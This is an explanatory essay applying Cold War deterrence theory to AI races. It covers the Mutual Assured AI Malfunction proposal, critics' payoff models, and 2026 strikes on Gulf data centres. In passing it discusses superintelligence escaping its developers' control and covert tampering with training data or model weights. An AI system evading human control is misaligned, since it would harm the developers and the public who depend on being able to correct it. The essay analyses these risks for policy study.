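# Deterrence by denial and strategic stability when AI systems and compute are held at risk

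## Deterrence, denial and stability: the ideas needed

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an act by making it expect to lose by acting. Strategists worked out most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each faced the other's nuclear weapons. Some analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence. They expect that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive lead over its rivals. Before that happens, the rivals could hold the project at risk, which means keeping a known, ready ability to damage the computers, power supply or software it depends on. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which every state would expect its rivals to disable any bid for AI dominance.

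Such threats might discourage a race or give each side reasons to attack early. The Cold War concepts help to judge which effect to expect, but strategists developed them for bombers, missiles and contested territory, and some fit AI badly.

### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence: From Cold War to Long War*, a review of work at the American think tank RAND, Long (2008) describes deterrence as manipulating an adversary's estimate of what it would gain and lose by acting. Deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that the act will not achieve what it wants. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, whether or not the act succeeds. For example, an army strong enough to stop an invasion at the border deters by denial, while a threat to bomb the invader's cities deters by punishment but does not defend the border.

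The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in a 1959 monograph, and in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) he tried to join deterrence and defence in a single theory. Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence works on its capability to do harm. Snyder did not think the line between denial and punishment was perfectly sharp. An army that repels an invasion, for example, also punishes the invader by killing many of its soldiers.

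Yamashita sets out the opponent's calculation with a formula from another political scientist, Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the opponent believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the deterring state responds, C is the cost to the opponent, R is the damage the opponent expects to suffer, and B is the benefit it hopes to gain. The formula counts B only when no response comes, so it assumes that a response wipes out the benefit, which fits denial. Under pure punishment, the opponent suffers the damage but keeps the benefit, so the condition becomes p(C + R) > B, which is harder to meet.

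Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 and a failed attempt means a loss of 20. Denial then deters an attempt if its chance of working is above about 83 per cent. If the prize is worth 1,000, that chance has to be above 98 per cent. A punishment of 500 deters an attempt on the smaller prize if the opponent thinks the chance of suffering it is above 20 per cent, but even a certain punishment of that size cannot deter an attempt on the larger one. People who fear a race to superintelligence generally think the prize is enormous. If a government shares that belief, moderate punishments will not deter it, and a threat of denial will do so only if it looks almost certain to work.

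States tend to be less likely to carry out threats that would do more damage. In Yamashita's account of Snyder, punishment threatens great damage with a low probability, because a state hesitates to use hugely destructive weapons against an enemy that can reply in kind. Denial threatens less damage with a higher probability, and the opponent can estimate that damage more easily. This favors denial wherever a state can achieve it. For much of the Cold War, neither superpower could. Long notes that intercontinental missiles made denial unpromising and that the threat to inflict harm came to dominate strategic thought.

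### Deterring an act and stopping one

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter published in 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make an opponent do something. The two differ in timing. A driver who parks across a road deters others, because whoever comes along next must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it, fast enough that only the other driver can avert the crash.

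Compellence therefore needs a deadline and a stated end point, which deterrence can do without. Without a deadline, an opponent has no reason to comply. Without a stated end point, an opponent told to "go back", unlike one told to "stop where you are", doesn't know how far to go. Strategists generally consider compellence harder than deterrence, which Long partly explains by citing psychological experiments in which people accept more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

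Threats against AI projects can involve both deterrence and compellence. Schelling observed that deterring someone from continuing an activity already under way has some of the character of compellence, since the threatening state may have to make the first move. This is less of a problem when the activity is discrete and well defined, such as spy-plane flights, and more of one when it is complex, ill defined and hard to observe, as in his example of subversion. AI development looks more like subversion in this respect, because companies train models continuously and use the same machines for research and for serving customers. Warning a rival against a step that nobody has yet taken, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, is deterrence, while demanding that it abandon a training run or shut a working data centre is compellence.

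When deterrence fails, a state may have to compel its opponent to undo what it has done. American warnings failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, and by the time President Kennedy resolved to resist, Schelling wrote, the United States had to get the missiles removed, which was more complicated. He thought that if a forbidden act takes time, a state can start resisting after it begins and still hope to change the opponent's mind, but if the act is completed at once, the failure of deterrence is final. Building data centres takes long enough for an opponent to reconsider, but AI progress might accelerate too suddenly for that once AI systems do the research.

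Every threat also includes a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that standing still is safe. Schelling thought Western governments neglected this promise because deterrent threats usually imply it. An enemy that expects to be attacked whatever it does has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner.

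### Striking first, and stability

Two motives for attacking first are easy to confuse. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival that is not about to strike from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is launched in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Long writes that some Americans considered, and a few advocated, a preventive war on the Soviet Union before it could build a significant nuclear force, and that officials later discussed one against China before its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States rejected both. A preventive attacker usually has months or years in which to choose its moment, while a pre-emptive attacker may think it has only hours.

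A disabling attack on an AI project, whether covert, cyber or physical, would ordinarily be preventive, because a half-trained model poses no imminent threat. If the project's owner saw the rival loading bombers for the raid and struck the airfield first, that strike would be pre-emptive.

Strategic stability is the condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up arms in response to each other (arms-race stability). Crisis stability can break down when one side fears an attack and the other, knowing this, fears that the first will strike out of fear. Each further layer of suspicion may raise the danger again. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it.

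Stability depends heavily on whether each side's weapons can destroy the other's. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles, all in silos whose positions the other side knows. Each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads reliably destroy a silo. Whichever state fires first can destroy the other's whole force with 67 missiles and keep 33. This is dangerous even if neither government wants war, because either could lose its whole force by waiting. If the missiles are instead on submarines that the enemy cannot find, firing first destroys none of them and brings retaliation, so a government that receives an alarming radar report can wait and check it.

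The submarines provide a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing an enemy's first blow. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterring an attack depends on this ability and that merely owning bombs does not supply it. He took up a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Even with the bombers at ten separate, heavily sheltered points, he put the chance of any one surviving at about one in a million. Survival was also only one hurdle among six. A retaliatory force had to

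- operate steadily in peacetime at a bearable cost,
- survive the attack,
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel,
- get past active defences, and
- destroy targets that the enemy had sheltered or dispersed.

Real forces fell between the silo and submarine extremes. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, a declassified American study, concluded that the planned US missiles and bombers could destroy a large fraction of Soviet missiles at fixed bases. But even a substantially larger American missile force would have left many hardened Soviet missiles standing, and submarine missiles at sea limited what a successful strike on land could achieve. By 1960 such reasoning had changed the aims of arms control. Schelling (1960), writing in *Dædalus*, described a new approach that accepted retaliatory forces and sought to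 make them more secure and less in need of striking quickly to avoid being destroyed.

Arms races have a different mechanism. Long explains it through the security dilemma, in which one state's measures to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, the first sees its fears confirmed, and the cycle continues even though both may have wanted only protection. Hidden submarines dampen this cycle somewhat, because extra missiles on the other side do not threaten them and so require no response.

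Improving one kind of stability can weaken the other. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), considered a treaty limiting missile numbers and asked how many missiles a state would need to have left after a first strike. Suppose it needs 100 and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state owns 200 missiles, an attacker must fire about 200 to bring it down to 100. If it owns 400, the attacker must fire about 800, two at every target. An attacker can therefore reduce its victim to 100 missiles with equal numbers under the lower ceiling, but would need twice as many missiles as its victim at the higher level.

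Governments do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent reassessment of Schelling, argues that the United States pursued both stability and coercion, although they often conflicted. Washington had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the promise was more believable if the United States could strike first and limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. The same ability would have given Soviet planners reason to fear a surprise attack.

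### What an attacker could hit

Large computer clusters, their power and cooling equipment, and the factories that make their chips are fixed in place and hard to replace. Software, including the finished model, can be copied in hours. Chips and people fall in between because they can be moved but not duplicated on demand.

A training cluster is a large number of specialised chips wired together closely enough to work on a single model. It fills a building or a campus, is visible in satellite images and takes many months to build. The biggest sites draw on the order of a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. They need continuous cooling, and their substations and transformers often stand in the open. An attacker who destroys the power or cooling equipment can idle the chips without damaging them. Large transformers are built to order, and delivery can take years.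 The owner can truck surviving chips to another site if it has one with enough power.

Chip factories take even longer to replace. An advanced one costs many billions of dollars and needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips. But chips already delivered would keep working after a factory was destroyed, so the effect would be delayed. The loss would also hurt all the factory's customers, quite possibly including firms in the attacking country.

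Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, can be copied quickly. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can carry in under half an hour. An owner with a backup abroad therefore keeps a finished model when a data centre burns, but needs other chips to run it. A physical attack mostly delays the owner, and the length of the delay depends on what other computing capacity the owner can find. Researchers matter too, because they have unwritten knowledge that takes newcomers years to acquire, but attacking them means killing civilians.

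A state that loses its data centres can keep its secure second strike, whereas losing its missile silos would take away its power to retaliate. It can still strike back with its missiles, aircraft and hackers, unless its armed forces have come to rely on the AI systems in those data centres.

### Two directions of denial

In Snyder's original setting, the defender practices denial on its own ground. With AI, both sides can practice it. One state can threaten to disable a rival's project, so that the rival expects its investment not to produce superintelligence. The rival can help the project survive an attack with backups, spare sites, guards or hardened buildings, so that the attacker expects to achieve nothing. Both fit the definition of deterrence by denial, but they work against each other, because the better a project can survive an attack, the less a threat to disable it deters.

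They also differ in how far they share the strengths that Snyder saw in denial. Surviving has most of them, because the owner prepares at home and its measures take effect without any fresh decision to use force. Disabling means reaching into another country, probably in peacetime, and breaking something valuable there. The attacker has to consider retaliation, which is also what makes threats of punishment doubtful. In the terms of George's formula, a threat to disable may be as unlikely to be carried out as a threat of punishment, yet do only the modest damage of denial. Covert sabotage would ease that problem if the attacker could expect to escape blame, but a state that relies on secrecy will find it awkward to advertise the ability, and an opponent cannot respond to a threat it has never heard of.

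## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, keep up with rivals in AI and chips, and deter those rivals from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable their projects. The deterrence proposal has attracted much of the criticism, partly because it combines a forecast with a recommendation. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to giving a rival dominance, and want governments to organise that sabotage so that it keeps the peace.

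### Why states would sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state's survival is at stake when a rival approaches superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may develop weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps including the means to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, the system may endanger every country. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that promises would not help much. They give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

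The fear of domination assumes a large gap between the leader and everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that such a gap would open. In April 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a few months will matter far more once AI systems do the research themselves. They quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a rival six months behind would be five years behind in technology. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, agreed that states would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident the gap would stay small. The commenter also counted stealing a model as a kind of disabling attack, since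 theft narrows the gap too.

Even a wide technical lead might not bring domination. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But the paper adds that unjustified fears of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. MAIM could also operate on mistaken fears, because it requires only that states believe a rival's AI lead would endanger them.

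There is little evidence of that belief so far. Mazarr found in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that very fast, lightly supervised AI research makes it harder for any government to control the result, and so harder to dominate the others. This partly weakens the fear of domination, but losing control of the AI would leave other countries no safer, so their motive for sabotage remains.

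States need the means for sabotage as well as a motive, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disable. The leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. Owners could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow them down in the race.

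Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard MAIM as the default state of affairs, needing no treaty, because states have both the motive and the means for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. But preparing an attack is a much smaller step than carrying one out. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that nuclear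 deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Norms may well change, but in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asked why, if states already have reason to stop each other's AI progress, nobody had seen them go beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

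### The escalation ladder and the rules around it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible actions on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model weights or chip production so that the model turns out badly.
3. Overt cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
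4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They call attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks" and treat physical strikes as a last resort. A state that starts with a mild attack gives its rival a chance to back down and can find out whether that attack is enough. Abecassis notes that the threat changes from denial to punishment at the top of the escalation ladder, because bombing a port or blocking trade does nothing to the AI project itself. Delaney's later version of the ladder is more severe and includes frequent assassinations of AI researchers, nuclear strikes on AI facilities, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States to wreck electronics across much of the country.

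Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose measures for maintaining MAIM, mostly to prevent misunderstandings and keep any clash small. Rivals should discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that a government that finds malware in a cooling system does not mistake it for the start of a general war. They should say which projects would provoke an attack and leave ordinary commercial uses of AI alone. The main example of a project that would provoke one is fully automated AI research, which the three call an "intelligence recursion". States should build large data centres far from cities, develop better cyberweapons so that they rarely need missiles, and keep advanced chips away from regimes that might ignore the threat. They should also avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

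Under the proposal, inspections would eventually replace some of the spying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot convincingly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it cannot see whether the rival has crossed it. To gain that leverage, the state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as AI projects that are not especially dangerous or assets outside AI.

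### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side has a secure second strike that could destroy the other. Under mutual assured destruction, each side lets the other keep its nuclear weapons and threatens to respond if it uses them. Under MAIM, a state would attack while its rival was still developing its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM rests on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. Strictly, most of these attacks would be preventive, and the original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for general readers by the people who proposed MAIM, uses looser language and urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project would "provoke retaliation".

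The distinction matters because critics had measured MAIM against nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation close to certain:

- A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger.
- The victim can see it coming.
- The victim knows who launched it.
- The victim's own weapons survive.
- Those weapons get through.
- Neither side is likely to lose control of its weapons.
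- Both sides understand all this beforehand.

They judged that MAIM lacks some of these and that the rest are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several are irrelevant. If state A disables state B's project, A does not need a force that can survive B's first strike. B also does not need to know who did it, because the risk of losing the project can discourage B whoever the saboteur is.

This answers the points about surviving forces and attribution, but a saboteur must still detect the project in time and have an attack that works. The defender who replied beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that uncertainty about both makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. Attribution also still matters for the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The rival will get that warning only if it realises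 that somebody sabotaged its failed training run, and it can hardly negotiate a way out without knowing who did it.

Mazarr objects that MAIM needs AI projects to stay open to attack, whereas nuclear peace in the Cold War rested on secure second strikes. Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed the opposite course. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress and to make their societies more resilient, while Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to discourage attacks by making the AI industry better able to survive them.

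### Predicting MAIM and recommending it

Someone can expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects and still dread the result. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, therefore separates the prediction from the recommendation. For simplicity the essay makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, although Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The prediction needs three premises, and each of the last two estimates assumes that the earlier premises hold:

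- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying them gives roughly 25 per cent. Delaney doubts the first premise mainly because influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and because nuclear forces cut off from outside networks would be hard to disable. China might hold back from attacking because it feared escalation or hoped to stay close behind by copying American models. The United States might back down because its public would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than dominating the world, and China could make a settlement easier by slowing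 its own projects too. But American hawks might refuse anything that looked like submission, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

The 25 per cent estimate is sensitive to modest changes, and would rise to 51 per cent if each premise had an 80 per cent chance. The second premise also fits deterrence awkwardly, because it requires an attack that does real damage, and a threat that worked perfectly would never lead to one. Delaney mentions that the United States might decide not to race if it expected to be attacked and then to back down, but the 25 per cent is mostly the chance that sabotage forces a country to stop, which Schelling would have called compellence.

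Whether to welcome MAIM depends on how one compares the possible outcomes. Delaney considers three: a war over AI that goes nuclear, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not interrupt. People will rank the slowdown and the race differently depending on how likely they think researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and on how they feel about a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates. How much risk of war they would accept for the slowdown depends on how bad they think a nuclear war would be.

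These rankings lead to opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM might leave data-centre security below the highest level, so that China could see what was going on and would not need missiles to interfere. An opponent would strengthen the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Delaney thinks supporters and opponents should both want research on verification, since even a regime that both countries accepted could collapse if one suspected the other of a secret project.

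### Whether the threat would deter

A government deciding whether to race has to compare its prospects under threat with what it would have if it stopped. Suppose that finishing first is worth V, that building costs C, and that stopping is worth R. A disabling attack wipes out the prize and may bring a further penalty K, such as damage to other industries. If q is the chance of being disabled, racing pays when

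(1 − q)V − C − qK > R

The letters here have different meanings from those in George's formula, which gives no value to stopping. The chance q is the product of the chances that the saboteur detects the project in time, has the resolve to attack, and succeeds.

With the invented values V = 100, C = 10 and R = 20, racing stops being worthwhile when q reaches 0.70 if losing the project is the only penalty, or about 0.47 if there is a further penalty of 50. The table shows how these thresholds move when the other values change, with C kept at 10.

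| Invented case | Threshold for q if K = 0 | Threshold for q if K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| V = 100, R = 20 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| V = 100, R = 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| V = 100, R = −20 | none: racing always pays | 0.73 |
| V = 1,000, R = 20 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Suppose the racing state puts the probability of detection at 0.8, resolve at 0.6 and success at 0.7. Each is better than even, but their product, q, is only about 0.34, below every threshold in the table. In the first case, racing would be worth about 56 without a further penalty and about 40 with one, compared with 20 for stopping. Even weapons that never failed would raise q only to 0.48, which is barely enough to deter racing when K is 50 and far too little when K is zero.

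Critics have questioned all three factors. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that detection is difficult because states may not see a rival's progress clearly enough. The target can also weaken a saboteur's resolve by making threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to consider that risk before sabotaging an American project, even if it used no missiles. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes work on deterring attacks on American AI assets and treats even partial success as worthwhile. It also warns that publicly naming those assets as strategic could advertise how valuable and vulnerable they are.

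The dispute over whether sabotage would work is partly about how many targets a saboteur would have to hit. Mazarr writes of hundreds of AI-related targets in each country, too many to strike without nuclear weapons, while MAIM's defenders have in mind the few data centres that train the most advanced models. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delay, since developers can resume from an earlier saved copy of a model. In war games about AI that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, and the results of such games depend on their designers' assumptions.

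The formula overstates how well the threat deters if an attack would only delay a project, because it assumes that an attack destroys the whole prize. In the first case, with no further penalty, a state that was certain to be attacked would still gain by racing if more than 30 per cent of the prize survived. A project that loses a year may keep most of its value if its rivals are two years behind, but very little if they are two months behind or can attack again.

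### If stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

Rehman and colleagues and Abecassis both argue that losing the project is too small a penalty. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers a disabling attack, so it might as well carry on. Under the formula, this is right if the state has already spent the building cost, expects nothing in return for stopping, and K is zero. It then loses the same amount either way, so any chance of finishing makes racing worthwhile, and the threat would deter it only if the attack were certain to succeed.

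The obvious remedy is to raise K by threatening things outside the project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would need to do this to match the size of the prize, but warns that it would replace a relatively stable threat of denial with a more dangerous threat of punishment. With q at 0.34 in the first case, K would have to exceed about 108, which is more than the prize. A heavier threat may also be harder to believe. If raising the penalty from 50 to 150 caused the saboteur's resolve to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, the value of racing would rise from about 40 to 48.

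Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might give up a race that looked worthwhile on average if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment or start a war. But fear of a rival can make leaders reckless, and a government that leaves AI to private firms may let them continue rather than hurt its chance of winning.

MAIM could also work by making restraint more valuable, a point the objection tends to leave out. R is low, or even negative, when stopping means that the rival wins. In the table's third case R is −20, which is worse than losing the 10 spent on a sabotaged project, so even certain sabotage does not deter without a further penalty. Under MAIM, however, a state that stops can still threaten to disable its rival's project. If it trusts that threat, it can stop without letting the rival win.

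Restraint offers no such protection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which presents a mathematical model of two players racing to deploy a system that may cause a catastrophe for both. A player that waits still suffers the catastrophe if the other's system fails, so the loss cancels out when players compare moving with waiting. Making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan finds two remedies, a penalty on the reckless player alone (roughly K) and a share of the prize for the loser (roughly R).

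The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that the other player is already racing. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before a race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. MAIM is meant to keep states in the situation before a race, or return them to it, by letting each stop the other. Whether this works depends on the same doubtful q. A state that thinks its rival has only a 34 per cent chance of disabling its project has little reason to stop, and stopping also looks dangerous if the state thinks its own chance of disabling the rival's project is no better.

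Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful about restraint even without threats. They start from a payoff table, meant only to rank the outcomes, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. With these payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the danger, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1. A state that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by joining in. Each government's choice therefore depends heavily on what it believes about the other, and a threat of sabotage could either reassure it that the rival will be stopped or convince it that the race has begun.

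### Steering a rival that keeps going

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a determined response, but they argue that MAIM would be useful even against one that did. Other states could attach their most severe threats to the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research, and so push their rival towards safer ones. A weaker threat could achieve this than would be needed to stop the project. In the first case, with q at 0.34 and no further penalty, the fast method is worth about 56. A slower method that offered a prize of 80 and provoked no attack would be worth 70, so the state would have reason to switch to it even if the threat were too weak to stop the race.

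The state would switch as long as the slower method kept more than about two-thirds of the prize, which is plausible if the prize is mainly economic. If the first to finish takes everything, the slower method may be worth very little, and MAIM's proponents fear races of that kind most. The saboteur would also have to tell from outside which method the state was using.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats can also raise a rival's costs, because it must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. In the formula, C rises, although q falls if the protection works. If a rival fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, they would take this as a sign of belligerent intentions and consider stronger measures justified. But a government that simply feared sabotage might do much the same.

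Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would slow AI but probably not halt it permanently. Better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the computing power a dangerous project needs, until destroying the largest data centres no longer stopped one. They also think MAIM works only if governments already believe that their rivals see advanced AI as a mortal danger or a route to dominance, and would act on that view. A government that did not realise this might provoke an attack it did not expect. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that such a delay could give researchers time to make AI safer, but they worry that governments would use it to build systems trained to seek power over their rivals.

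## Physical attacks on data centres and the wars of 2026

A missile or drone strike on a data centre is near the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, and before 2026 analysts mostly had to guess at its effects. Since March, Iran has hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Russia has hit those of Ukrainian internet companies, and Ukraine has hit three that belong to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The attacks, mostly by drone, put some sites out of action for months. Much of the computing resumed much sooner because owners and customers moved it to other machines.

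### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states. Early on 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. At the time, it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards later took responsibility for the strikes in Bahrain and, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Slips 2%*, cited Amazon's support for American forces as justification.

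The explosions seem to have wrecked few servers directly. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* gives figures from an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. In the Dubai building that was hit directly, 14 racks (cabinets of servers) stopped working and the strike affected five more. Water from the fire-suppression system then spread through the building, and the cooling failed.

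AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. This separation protects customers against a fire or a failed generator, but the zones usually lie within about 100 kilometres of each other, and an enemy with enough drones can hit several. In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and another in April, and the whole region then went down.

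The Telegraph India's *Amazon services halted in Bahrain, UAE due to damaged cloud regions* reported that at the end of April, AWS stopped billing customers in Bahrain and the UAE and expected repairs to take several months. By mid-September, it had given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) adds that engineers were still working on the other two Emirati zones and that AWS would give no further updates on Bahrain until early 2027.

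These delays are a poor guide to repair times in a country at peace. Fighting continued around the damaged buildings, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in. Iran also kept attacking. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), although Amazon's cloud region there had been offline since April. But an attacker that wants a rival's AI project to stay disabled would presumably interfere with repairs too.

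Most customers avoided the worst disruption. Within days of the first strike, AWS urged them to move elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved to another region overnight and reported full service the next day. In an internal memo described in Republic World's *Amazon Confirms Damage to AWS Centres in Dubai, Bahrain*, Amazon told its teams to free as much capacity as possible elsewhere for the customers who were moving. Few companies own enough data centres around the world to do this, but several of the leading AI developers or their suppliers do.

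### The threat to Stargate UAE

In late March, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology giants and G42, an Emirati AI firm. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies as partners. The video included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, in The Straits Times). The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

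Iran renewed the threats in October. Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, said data centres and AI facilities across the Gulf could become targets if the war resumed. Other officials described plans to cut undersea cables and prevent their repair. *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, in The Straits Times, quotes Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, who thinks Iran wants to discourage a new war by making Gulf governments and American executives fear for their investments.

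Iran's threat against Stargate UAE is a real case of a state holding AI infrastructure at risk, but Iran is using it as deterrence by punishment. It wants to prevent an attack on itself and has shown no particular interest in stopping anyone from building a more capable model. It threatens Stargate UAE because the site is expensive and American companies care about it, whereas under MAIM a state would threaten an AI project because of what the project might produce.

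The threats have affected the design of Gulf projects more than the decision to build them. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE would probably spread the later phases across the country and was considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase was to go ahead with some extra protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, though the threats may not be the reason.

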